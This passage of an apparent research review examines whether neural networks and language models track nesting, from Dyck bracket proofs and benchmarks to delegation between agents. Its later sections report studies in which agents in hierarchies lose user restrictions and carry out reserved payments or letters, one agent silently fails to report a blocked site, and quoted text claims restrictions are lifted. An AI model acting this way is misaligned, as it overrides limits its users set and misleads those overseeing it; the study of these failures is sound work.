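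There are only 2,446 possible views, so a computer can check them all. Mohsenvand proves that if the network is correct on every view, it is correct on numbers of any length, and he checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The trained network passed all 2,446 checks in three and a half minutes on a laptop. It always scored the correct output at least 3.02 higher than the next-best one, so rounding differences of less than 1.51 in each score can't change an answer.

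One could apply the same design to brackets. The network would take the next symbol and the top of the stack as input, and output push, pop, accept or reject. With eight bracket types, there are 17 possible symbols (16 brackets and an end marker) and nine possible stack tops (one for each type, plus an empty stack). Checking all 17 × 9 = 153 cases would cover every depth.

But the ordinary code would then be storing the stack, so the proof wouldn't show whether a network can track nesting by itself. The code also has to be correct, and the Lean proofs in *Sketchpad* don't cover the code that lays out the problems and moves between cells.

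Mohsenvand also proves that the limited view is essential. If each step can read the steps before it, as when a language model writes out its reasoning, no finite set of tests is enough. His counterexample is a network that looks up the correct answer but has one additional attention head. This head adds

4Rk / (e^c + n)

to the score of a wrong answer. Here R is the margin by which the correct answer leads, n is the number of earlier tokens, k is the number of those tokens that record an event, and c is the head's attention score for a marker at the start.

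The network makes an error once this amount exceeds R. If the longest test has M tokens, Mohsenvand sets e^c to 3M + 5, which is 305 for M = 100. With 100 events in 100 tokens, the head adds 400R/405, which is slightly too little to change the answer. With 102 events in 102 tokens, it adds 408R/407, and the network fails. The network therefore passes every test with a positive margin and makes its first error on an input two tokens longer than the longest test. Someone who reads the weights can find c and calculate where the failure begins.

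### How far proofs about trained networks have got

A second recent project, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), proves the correctness of networks that do carry information from step to step. Mohsenvand trains a layer that works alongside a frozen language model. The language model reads statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the layer combines them to determine whether one person is another's ancestor. A chain of parents can have any length, much as nesting can have any depth.

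The layer runs in a loop and keeps only yes-or-no values between passes, so those values cannot drift. Each trained layer can be written as a finite table. Two finite checks on this table can prove that the layer never outputs yes when the correct answer is no, and that it finds every true chain in time.

Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task from examples with at most 16 statements. The checks proved all 23 correct for any number of statements, and Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The checks rejected all five unsuccessful runs. One of those five was right on all 3,000 random test cases when it ran until its values stopped changing, but it failed on chains of four or more statements when it ran for the number of passes the system actually uses.

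The proofs assume that the language model has read each statement correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor, and that the question is about two different people. The largest language model in the experiments read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly, but the proofs do not establish this accuracy.

Verification work on standard transformers has mostly checked programs that describe what such networks can do, rather than trained weights. Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP programs. The verifier translates a program into a language used for control software, then runs an existing model checker, which either proves that a property holds for every input or finds a counterexample. It can, for example, prove that two programs accept the same strings.

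They used the verifier to search for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. Whenever a candidate was wrong, the verifier returned a string that exposed the error, and the search continued with that string added to the examples. This took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds for Dyck-1, and 27 rounds and about 155 seconds for the one-type language with a depth cap of 2. With caps of 3 and 12, the search found no verified program within the 300-second limit, although programs found from examples alone scored 98% on test strings.

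No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts at least one string, so this verifier can't succeed on every program, though it can still prove many programs correct. The larger problem is that a proof about a C-RASP program applies to a trained transformer only if someone also proves that the transformer computes the same thing. Jiang and colleagues note that training doesn't produce an equivalent C-RASP program, and that existing translations work only for certain idealised transformers.

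A more direct approach would limit how much the network's output can change when its input changes, for example with a Lipschitz bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this doesn't suit the problem, because the bounds become looser with every layer and making them tight would prevent attention from concentrating on one position. Hahn's theorem on soft attention supports this by showing that networks with such a limit can't predict closing brackets confidently on long strings. The paper also recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as a regular language, so that a verifier can reason about the whole set at once. Every Dyck-(k,m) is a regular language, so it meets this condition.

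Software for writing these proofs is improving. *TorchLean* (2026) introduces a framework that uses the same definition of a network to run it and to prove things about it in Lean. This avoids the common risk of proving something about a slightly different network from the one in use. But someone still has to find a property of the network's state that holds before and after every symbol, and none of these works does so for an ordinary trained LSTM or transformer on Dyck languages.

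Even then, a proof could cover only depths that the network can handle. A recurrent network has fixed memory, so any correct theorem about how it handles nesting has to include a depth limit. The theorem could still cover strings of every length that stay within that depth, which no finite set of tests on the network's answers can do without a further assumption.

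## How do large language models do on nested tasks, and what does written reasoning change?

Unlike the networks described so far, large language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text and program code rather than from bracket strings, and they can write intermediate text before they answer. Writing this text lets a transformer overcome the limits of a single pass, because it can record the open brackets there. How well models use this ability is less clear, because the direct bracket tests are awkwardly designed and most of the scores are for models that stronger ones have since replaced.

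### Bracket tests of pretrained models

The early standard was the Dyck task in BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection of 23 tasks on which language models had not beaten the average human rater. The model reads an unfinished string with four types of bracket and writes the closing brackets that complete it. After `( [ ] { (`, the answer is `) } )`. The answer closes the whole stack from the top down, so it tests whether the model has tracked every open bracket. But the questions and answers have been on the public web since 2022, so newer models may have seen them in training.

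Altabaa and colleagues asked for a much longer answer, in which the model listed every legal next symbol after every prefix of a string, from the empty prefix to the whole string. They tested GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task, gave three solved examples and then a complete, correct string. Strings had 8 to 128 bracket pairs, with 128 strings at each size, and an answer counted only if every list was entirely correct. The team switched off reasoning, the text that some models write before their answer.

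No model reached 90% at 128 pairs on any of the four main Dyck languages, which had one or two bracket types and a depth cap of 4 or none. (Gemini did not take the capped test with two types.)

This is weak evidence about tracking, because all-or-nothing scoring is as harsh here as it was for the small trained models. A string of 128 pairs requires 257 lists, so a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each list right would score under 8%. A model that skipped a list would also put all the later ones in the wrong place, even if it tracked the open brackets correctly throughout.

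With reasoning off, the same models also failed at the largest size on tasks with a one-word answer, such as deciding whether at least half of 128 bits are 1, so the format doesn't fully explain the failures.

Altabaa and colleagues then repeated the tests on GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning. It solved most of the other tasks up to the largest size, but still did not solve Dyck. They think the answer format is the likely reason. GPT-5 also failed binary addition, which fits this explanation because that task has a long answer too, although many of those responses ran out of tokens. It also failed one task with a short answer, which required looking up three bits and combining them.

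The format reveals part of the solution. Each list shows which closing bracket matches the top of the stack, and the model can reread its earlier lists. After a closing bracket, the correct list is the same as the one just before the matching opening bracket, so a model that finds that opening bracket can copy the list. The test therefore lets the model use more than a single pass even with reasoning off.

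A fairer test would ask the model for the closing brackets missing from an unfinished string, as BIG-Bench Hard did, but with newly sampled strings. If ten brackets are open, the answer has ten symbols whether the string has 20 symbols or 20,000. The tester could then vary depth and length separately and score each closing bracket.

### Writing the stack down

A transformer does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token it writes. The new token then joins the input, so the next pass can build on it. In their review of the theory, Altabaa and colleagues note that Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that idealised transformers can carry out any computation if they can write enough intermediate tokens. They also describe later work on how a model's power depends on the number of tokens it may write. These results concern what transformers can compute in principle, so they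 don't show that a trained model will write anything useful.

For brackets, the useful text is simple. After reading the string, the model copies out one symbol per line and writes the stack as it stands after that symbol. Suppose every bracket and every line break takes one token:

| Symbol copied | Stack written after it | Tokens on the line | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 3 | 3 |
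| `[` | `( [` | 4 | 7 |
| `]` | `(` | 3 | 10 |
| `{` | `( {` | 4 | 14 |
| `(` | `( { (` | 5 | 19 |
| `)` | `( {` | 4 | 23 |
| `}` | `(` | 3 | 26 |
| `)` | empty | 2 | 28 |

The model needs only the line above and the next symbol to produce each line. It copies the previous stack, then adds the symbol if it is an opening bracket or leaves out the last bracket in the stack if the symbol is a closing one. This operation is the same at depth 3 and at depth 300, so the number of layers no longer has to grow with the depth.

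A recurrent network wouldn't gain from written reasoning in the same way. It can write the same lines, but it can use them later only through its fixed-size state.

Writing the full stack of open brackets after each symbol takes two tokens per symbol plus the sum of all the depths. For a string that opens m brackets and then closes them all, this is m² + 4m tokens. Writing only the current depth takes about three tokens per symbol, but to close a bracket, the model then has to find the latest opening bracket at the right depth. The two-layer transformer of Yao and colleagues does the same lookup, but it has to compute the depths internally.

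| Depth m | Symbols in the string | Tokens, whole stack on each line | Tokens, depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 140 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,400 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,004,000 | 6,000 |

When a model writes out its reasoning, its context window (the most text it can take in at once) limits how many levels of nesting it can track. The window has to hold both the string and the written lines. A window of a million tokens has room for 997 levels if the model writes the whole stack each time, and for roughly 125,000 if it writes only the depth. Unlimited nesting would still need unlimited memory, because the model's context now serves as its memory and has a fixed size.

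Copying errors may limit the depth a model can handle before the context window does. A wrong bracket in one line is copied into the next and stays until the model removes it or rechecks the original string. The whole-stack method writes m² stack entries for a string of depth m. If the model gets one entry in a million wrong, independently, its chance of writing every entry correctly drops below 90% at about 325 levels, when the window is still mostly empty. With one error in 100,000, the corresponding depth is about 103 levels. Writing only the depth leaves far fewer tokens to get wrong, but the model must then search for the opening bracket that matches each closing one.

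Other kinds of intermediate text would also work. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained small models to replace the innermost parts of a formula with their values and pass the shorter formula to the next round.

### Do models benefit from writing?

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five models to answer True or False to whether a string of brackets was properly nested. The models, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, are smaller relatives of its reasoning model R1 and have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The strings had three bracket types and up to 500 brackets, with 100 strings at each size, and a model could write up to 75,000 tokens per string.

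Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the strings got longer. For the larger models it levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would give. For the smaller ones it approached zero, because they often gave no answer.

Laber and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model's performance declines with a decay scale of 34 brackets, using the better-fitting of their two statistical models and the recommended sampling setting. This means that the gap between the model's performance and its final level shrinks to about 37% of its initial size at 34 brackets and to 5% at 100. A model that had about a 1-in-34 chance of making an unrecoverable error at each bracket, and guessed after making one, would show the same pattern.

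Larger language models did little better on this measure. The scale was 27 brackets for the smallest model and never exceeded 45. The other statistical model gives the largest language model a scale of 362 because it requires all five language models to decline towards the same final level, but it predicts held-out results much less accurately.

Laber and colleagues produced each incorrect string by deleting one bracket from a correct one. This flaw should have made the test easier, because the numbers of opening and closing brackets always differ in incorrect strings and a model could answer by counting. Nearly all the larger models' answers contained the word "stack", and the individual answers the researchers read also suggested that the models used a stack rather than a shortcut. Although these models described the right method, their results on long strings were close to guessing.

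The results don't separate length from depth either, because longer strings also tend to be deeper. The generator opens a bracket 60% of the time until it has placed all its opening brackets, typically about five-sixths of the way through the string, then closes those still open. A typical string therefore reaches a depth of about a sixth of its length, or 17 levels for 100 brackets and 83 for 500.

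The largest model's correct answers averaged about 6,100 tokens on strings of about 118 brackets, and the fitted curve reaches about 14,400 tokens at 500 brackets. Writing the whole stack on every line would take about 22,000 tokens at 500 brackets, so the model probably didn't keep a full written record of the longest strings, although it wrote enough for a shorter record. Some of its correct answers on these strings must also have been lucky guesses.

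A study with a simpler kind of state gives a direct comparison of answers with and without written steps. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people standing in a line, then up to ten swaps, and asked where one person stood relative to another. They call the number of swaps the "depth", but nothing is nested here. There are only six possible orders however many swaps take place, so the test is closer to one of length. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the scores are for ten swaps:

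| Model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 47% |
| Mixtral | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 52% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

Written reasoning helps only models that can reliably update what they have written. It helped the larger Llama a great deal, while GPT-4o didn't need it. Always giving the most common answer would score 56%, and the three weakest models remained near chance even with written steps. Writing did raise GPT-3.5's score from 54% to 85% after a single swap, but it didn't help after five.

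Errors in the written steps also matter for nested formulas. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) tested general-purpose language models on propositional logic formulas with clauses inside clauses. The models struggled with deep nesting even when they were trained on the task, wrote out long reasoning, or reviewed their own answers. Small errors in the inner clauses carried over into the outer ones. This task requires more than bracket matching, because the model must work out a truth value at each level as well as track the structure.

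Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, asked models to show their working, such as each change to a stack, on 115 tasks of increasing theoretical difficulty. Scores fell as the languages became more complex, and the failures often involved deep recursion or information that the model had to retain for a long time. Results kept improving as models computed for longer, with no hard limit, but practical reliability would have required a prohibitive amount of computation. This is compatible with the theory that a model can solve the problem if it writes enough text, which doesn't guarantee that it will do so efficiently or without mistakes.

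### Nested code and data

Models do better on JSON, a text format in which braces enclose groups of data that can contain further groups. In *LatentMD* (2026), nine models produced JSON with braces nested to various depths, including five levels or more, and every output was valid. With only one kind of bracket, though, a counter is enough to close the braces correctly.

The same models often failed on Python strings that begin and end with three quotation marks. When the text inside also had to contain three quotation marks, the four models in the largest group averaged 31.7% valid code, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero. The inner marks end the string early because the opening and closing marks are identical, so a better stack would not prevent this error the way it could prevent a lost bracket.

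*SO-Bench* (November 2025) tests how well models turn images into JSON that follows a given schema, a description of the required structure. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the schema more than 95% of the time, even when the schema had more than six levels. The rate for a 4-billion-parameter model dropped by around 40%.

*Structure-BiEval* (January 2026) reports less favourable results. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.93 on simple data but 0.69 on data nested more than three levels deep. On the nested data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 67.6%, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1, though R1 lost almost nothing on text full of code symbols. A reasoning model can therefore be worse at nested data than an ordinary one, but the comparison can't establish that reasoning caused the drop, because the two models also differ in other ways.

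Valid output can also contain serious mistakes. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a flat list of 48 records and asked for the same records as nested JSON, with all the grouping rules in the prompt. In the main version, with five levels of grouping, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Many of its errors came from closing a group too early, which put the next records one or more levels too high. Ministral 3 8B instead left a group open, so the following group ended up inside it.

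The larger models did much better. Qwen3.5-27B got 20 of 24 arrangements completely right and Gemma 4 31B got 23. Both got all 24 right on an arrangement with two levels, but 12 of 24 on another with five. The arrangements also differ in how many branches they have at each level, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the difference to depth alone.

In one of their remedies, the model writes each record with its full path, such as the school, class and student it belongs to, instead of opening a group and having to close it later. This resembles writing down the stack, because each entry states everything a stack would have to hold. With this format and the input sorted to match the output, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B got all 48 new arrangements right. Neither change alone was enough for all three models.

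### When a program keeps the stack

A language model can also write and run a few lines of code that check a string of 10,000 brackets with an ordinary stack, so it may succeed where it would fail alone. The model still has to choose the right program, pass it the right string and read the result correctly. If it retypes the 10,000 brackets and gets one in 100,000 wrong on average, the program receives the correct string only about 90% of the time. Passing the original file straight to the program avoids these copying errors.

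Some evidence suggests that writing code helps models process nested data. *Less Is More* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that wrote code to read JSON did 3% to 50% better than models that read it directly. The model must still understand the structure well enough to write the code. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), cutting the JSON down to the relevant parts improved accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, with gains for both direct answers and code. The researchers used the known solution to decide what to keep, so these gains are an upper bound.

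The workshop paper on propositional formulas instead used a parser to turn each formula into a tree, which the language model then evaluated one part at a time. This let models handle deeper formulas, but not perfectly. The model could still get a truth value wrong even though the parser kept track of the nesting.

Constrained decoding also helps models, though less visibly. While the model writes, separate software keeps track of the open brackets and blocks any token that would break a given grammar. Major providers now offer this for JSON, so a perfect validity score may partly reflect the software. Valid JSON can still close a group too early or too late, and when Zhang and colleagues enforced only valid JSON, these errors hardly changed. Enforcing the exact shape of the required tree corrected all of Ministral's outputs. It also stopped Gemma from closing groups early, but Gemma usually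 left out an entire top-level group until the grammar also fixed the number of those groups.

These set-ups keep the open brackets in different places, so a test has to specify which one it measures:

| System | Where it keeps the open brackets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers directly | its internal vectors | the network may lose or confuse brackets |
| Model with written reasoning | the text in its context | copying errors, or a full context window |
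| Model with constrained decoding | partly in the software that blocks tokens | valid output with a group closed at the wrong point |
| Model that calls a program | the program's memory | a wrong program, a miscopied string or a misread result |

The score of the whole system is the useful one for someone who always runs a model with a parser, but it doesn't apply to the model when the parser is missing or the model doesn't call it. A tester can measure the difference by running the same strings with and without the parser available, and recording when the model uses it.

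## Do bracket tests predict how models handle nested instructions, scopes and delegations?

No published study appears to test the same models on both brackets and nested instructions, scopes or delegations and compare the results. In some applied tests, accuracy falls with nesting depth much as it does on brackets. But those tasks also need abilities that bracket matching doesn't require, so a bracket score is only weak evidence that a model will succeed or fail at them.

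### A delegation written as brackets

Suppose a user asks agent A to prepare supplier payments but not to send any money. A passes the invoices to agent B and adds that B may use only October's. B passes the adding-up to agent C and adds that C must not edit any files. When C finishes, control returns to B, then to A, then to the user. In brackets, this is `( [ { } ] )`:

| Event | Open brackets | In control | Restrictions in force |
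|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives A the task | `(` | A | no payments |
| A delegates to B | `( [` | B | no payments, October only |
| B delegates to C | `( [ {` | C | no payments, October only, no edits |
| C returns to B | `( [` | B | no payments, October only |
| B returns to A | `(` | A | no payments |
| A reports to the user | empty | user | none |

In delegation, each handoff opens a bracket and each return closes one. The bracket type stands for a task and the restriction that came with it, and depth is the number of unfinished tasks. Distance is the amount of text between a handoff and its return. An agent might read 200 invoices before returning, which adds a lot of distance but no depth.

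Two things can go wrong when a delegated task ends. After C finishes, B might drop the October restriction too, as if two levels had closed, and break a rule by including September's invoices. Or B might leave work undone because it still refuses to edit files, although that restriction ended with C's task.

Variable scopes in code have a similar structure. Suppose a program sets x to 1, then opens a block that declares its own x and sets it to 2. Inside that block is another block that sets only y. In the innermost block x is 2, and after both blocks close x is 1 again.

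Quotations nest too. A user might ask for a summary of a report that quotes an email, which quotes a note reading "delete the old invoices". The model should describe that instruction rather than follow it. When the quotations end, the model has to attribute the text to the report's author again.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model needs only the top of the stack to choose the right closing bracket. Delegated permissions can depend on every open level. Suppose A forbids payments and delegates a task to B, who delegates part of it to C. The model has to check every open level to decide whether C may send a payment, because the rule against payments is at the bottom of the stack. For a variable x, the model needs the innermost open block that sets x, which may not be the top one.

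A system can make delegation more like bracket matching by copying all the restrictions at each handoff, so that the top entry includes everything below it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as authority attenuation, which means that no agent passes on more authority than it received. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also calls for it when agents delegate repeatedly. C then has to read only its own instructions, but every handoff must copy the restrictions correctly.

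Real scopes often end without a marker. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes permissions with an expiry time among its types of delegation. If B's access to the invoices ends at 5 p.m., nothing in the conversation may show it, so the model has to know the time. A forwarded email may run straight into the sender's own comments, and an agent may crash without returning.

A return from a delegated task also carries information, unlike a closing bracket. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one agent asked another to look up GDP growth on the World Bank website. The second agent couldn't open a page because the site blocked automated visitors, but it didn't report this, so the first kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. The nesting was still correct, because control returned to the right level each time.

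Parallel delegations don't have to nest. If A starts B and C at the same time and B finishes first, the record is `( [ ) ]`, which isn't a Dyck string. The system then needs a labelled list of open tasks instead of a stack. This can be easier to learn. Suzgun and colleagues found that small LSTMs learned strings in which bracket types may cross, but failed on Dyck-2.

Inner text can also resemble or contradict outer text. A quoted email might contain the sentence "all restrictions are now lifted", but the restrictions set outside the email still apply. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in code. If one model calls another and both write code in a shared environment, the called model can overwrite a variable that its caller set. The paper's language, SPELL, prevents this by keeping each model's variables local. In a Dyck string, by contrast,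 a completed inner pair never changes what the outer brackets mean.

A model that matches brackets perfectly at depth 50 could still let a delegate send a payment that an earlier instruction prohibited, because it used only the latest instruction. Poor bracket matching also doesn't rule out reliable behavior in practice, since ordinary software can manage the handoffs and repeat the current restrictions at every step.

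### From brackets to nested tool calls

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link between the two kinds of task. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, they ran one experiment on brackets and another on tool calls. In the bracket experiment, they wrote plans with nested subgoals as strings with eight types of bracket, and trained 120 small transformers to name the subgoal that each closing bracket ends. Every plan had 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, whatever its depth, and a plan counted as solved only if all 48 answers were correct.

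Models trained on deeper plans could handle deeper plans. Models trained to depth 2, 4, 6 and 8 solved at least half of the plans up to depths of 2, 4–5, 6–9 and 9–12 respectively. Models with 2 layers did about as well as models with 12, although the paper's theory ties the depth limit to the number of layers. A program cut deeper plans into shallow pieces and gave them to the model one at a time. Among models that had learned their training depths, this raised success from at most 4% to an average of at least 98.7%.

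The second experiment tested 11 open-weight language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt defined short functions that call one another, and the models had to give the value of the outermost one. For example, `lamp` adds 2 to its input, `door` calls `lamp` and adds 3, and `bell` calls `door` and adds 1, so `bell(4)` is 10. Comment lines kept the prompt the same length at every depth. The models could write at most eight tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

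Accuracy was 88% to 100% with one function, at most 52% with four and at most 15% with eight. Handling one function per call raised accuracy on chains of eight to between 43% and 99% for eight of the models, but the three OLMo-2 models gained almost nothing. With 24 functions handled this way, Mistral-Small-24B got 70% right, which corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per call if errors are independent.

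The two experiments show the same pattern, but no model was tested on both, so they can't show that one score predicts the other. The tool-call task also doesn't need a stack, because every function adds a constant and a model can follow the chain of names and add the constants in any order. The task tests whether a model can follow a chain, but not whether it returns to the right level.

Existing bracket scores for large models don't show whether bracket tests predict how well models handle delegation. None of the models that Altabaa and colleagues tested passed at the largest size, so that result can't separate models that are good at delegation from those that are bad at it. *Logic Before Language* (2026) studies a different kind of transfer by training models on formal derivations before ordinary text and tracking their progress on 17 language tasks. Formal training could improve a model's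 language skills even if its bracket score didn't predict them.

### Layered instructions and nested code

Several recent benchmarks test applied nesting directly. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, wrote 600 prompts whose requirements apply to the whole response, to a section of it, or to a part of a section. A prompt might require three sections, two subsections within the first, and a particular word within one of those. The table gives the percentage of prompts with every requirement met, and the percentage of single requirements met, for the two best of seven models:

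| Depth | GPT-5.5, whole prompts | GPT-5.5, single requirements | Claude Opus 4.6, whole prompts | Claude Opus 4.6, single requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 95.2 | 78.7 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 49.3 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 28.0 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 66.9 | 22.7 | 61.1 |

Scores drop most at the first level of nesting. Beyond it, whole-prompt scores keep falling but the share of single requirements met does not, so the further fall may only reflect that deeper prompts contain more requirements. The scoring also contributes, because a model that leaves out a section fails every requirement inside it. Some of the hardest requirements were exact counts of characters or words, which have little to do with nesting. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have replaced them.

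Mao and Chen also checked how deeply people nest such requirements in practice. Of 606 prompts from real applications that specified an output format, 411 had some nesting, but only 25 reached depth 3 or more.

Instructions can also be layered without nesting. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled each instruction with a privilege number and told the model to follow the one with higher privilege when two conflicted. Privilege did not depend on position, so a stack would not help. On tasks with up to 12 privilege levels, the best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

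In that benchmark's coding tasks, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when the number of levels rose from 6 to 12. The number of levels may not be the cause, because the easier version contained no conflicts and the harder one contained up to 11. For five of six models, small changes to the privilege numbers that kept their order also changed the pass-or-fail result on at least 8% of the tasks. A bracket test would not detect this sensitivity, because its symbols have no such irrelevant details.

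For nested code, Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, made up small programming languages for moving a robot around a grid. The prompt gave the grammar, with meaningless words in place of familiar keywords such as "loop", and the model had to turn English instructions into a program with loops and conditions up to ten levels deep. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed each check:

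| Model | Follows the grammar | Robot ends in the right state | Has the right nested structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

A program can close all its brackets correctly and still put a command inside the wrong loop. The last column may overstate this problem, because two programs with different structures can do the same thing. The middle column can miss errors, because a single run doesn't execute the branches its conditions skip.

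Li and colleagues also varied the depth limit for one model, MiMo-V2-Flash. As the limit rose from 2 to 20, the share of programs that followed the grammar fell from 42% to 10%, and the share with the right structure fell from 39% to 0.5%. Their generator makes deeper programs longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of depth, in tasks where function calls use one another's results. With ten functions in every task, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time at dependency depth 1 and less than 30% of the time at depths 4 to 8. But it did slightly better at depths 8 and 9, where the calls form a single chain, than at depths 5 to 7, where they branch, so the shape of the task matters as well as its depth.

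NESTful, an older benchmark of 1,861 tasks, also tests calls that feed into other calls. It gives every result a unique label (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026), so a model can refer to any earlier result by name without remembering which call is still open.

### Delegation between agents

The most direct measurements of delegation cover only three levels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions, such as sending a letter or issuing a payment. The agents also had the tools for those reserved actions. The study compared a single agent with groups of equals and with hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to the agents that use the tools. The table shows the share of tasks in which a hierarchy carried out a reserved action:

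| Levels of supervisors | Average of five models | GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 39.5% |

A single agent did this in at most 1% of tasks, so the same models were much less reliable when a hierarchy separated them from the user. But deeper hierarchies also had more agents, more handoffs and more chances to use the tools. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared or weakened at the first handoff, regardless of the number of levels. Depth seems to have mattered mainly because it gave agents more opportunities to act after a restriction had already been lost.

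The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the final action alone is a poor measure. In Sol's hierarchies, the restriction was missing or weaker when it reached the acting agent in 35% to 64% of tasks, but Sol still rarely carried out the reserved action. With a weaker model as the worker, similar losses led to many more violations, which a test of Sol on its own would not have predicted.

Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. The first attached a set of permissions to each handoff and allowed agents only to narrow it, as authority attenuation requires. This prevented every reserved action, but supervisors narrowed the permissions too far and blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task needed. The second checked each action against the user's original request. It let a few reserved actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls. Checking the original request worked better than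 relying on a chain of copies, and it resembles the way a transformer can look back at an opening bracket instead of carrying it forward.

A restriction can also remain in the text but no longer read as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, took cases in which one agent had correctly noticed a missing approval and rewrote the handoff in various ways before another agent acted on it. Compression over several simulated handoffs weakened or removed the restriction in 97.2% of cases, and the second agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. One handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. Bracket tests have no equivalent of this error, because a bracket is either in the string or not.

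These rates come from handoffs designed to stress-test restrictions, and the number of handoffs changed together with their wording and format. Sun and colleagues' repair experiment is more informative because it shows that the agents could apply the rule when the handoff stated it fully. They took 64 damaged handoffs and restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. The second agent then recognised the restriction in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

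None of these studies tests the whole payments example. The restrictions in *MasDrift* come from the user and should last for the entire task, whereas B and C in the payments example each work under a restriction that a supervisor added and that ends when they return. No published benchmark appears to test models on what is allowed after each return as such delegations nest more deeply.

Real systems delegate to widely varying depths. *SearchSwarm* (2026) doesn't give its sub-agents the tool for delegating, so delegation stops after one level. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), one agent reached a recursion depth of 66 through tail calls, in which an agent hands over all the remaining work as its last step. Each agent also passed on the full history. An agent has nothing left to do when a tail call returns, so this depth is much less demanding than 66 levels at which every agent has to resume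 its own task under its own restrictions.

### What long-context benchmarks measure

Long-context benchmarks mainly test whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The simplest kind hides one sentence in filler and tests whether the model can retrieve it, so only the length grows. RULER, a 2024 benchmark from Nvidia, adds tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments scattered through the text. BABILong, from the same year, hides short stories in long filler, and some of its questions require the model to track where people or objects have moved. These tasks require the model to track some state, but they have no nested levels that restore an earlier set of rules when they close.

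| Test | What grows | Does closing a level restore an earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence hidden in filler | length | no |
| Variable chains in RULER | length and, separately, the chain | no |
| Stories in BABILong | length | no |
| People swapping places (Rezaee and colleagues) | number of swaps | no |
| Nested plans (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) | depth, at a fixed length | yes |
| Nested tool calls (same study) | chain of functions, at a fixed prompt length | no |
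| Office tasks (Xu and colleagues) | levels, agents and handoffs together | no |

A model can do well on the first kind of test and still apply the wrong restriction after a return. Shortening the context doesn't necessarily cause that error. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models worked from a full context, a shortened one that kept the user's restrictions, and a shortened one that left them out. No model overstepped its authority when the restrictions were present, but all five did so substantially more often when they were missing.

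Splitting a long task between agents therefore involves a trade-off. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) used a bookkeeping task to measure how much accuracy a single agent lost as its context grew and how much was lost at each handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that splitting the work would outperform a single agent beyond a depth of 10. It did so at depths of 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction at every depth. But a ledger requires a running balance, not a stack, so the threshold of 10 doesn't carry over to nested restrictions.

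### A test closer to the real task

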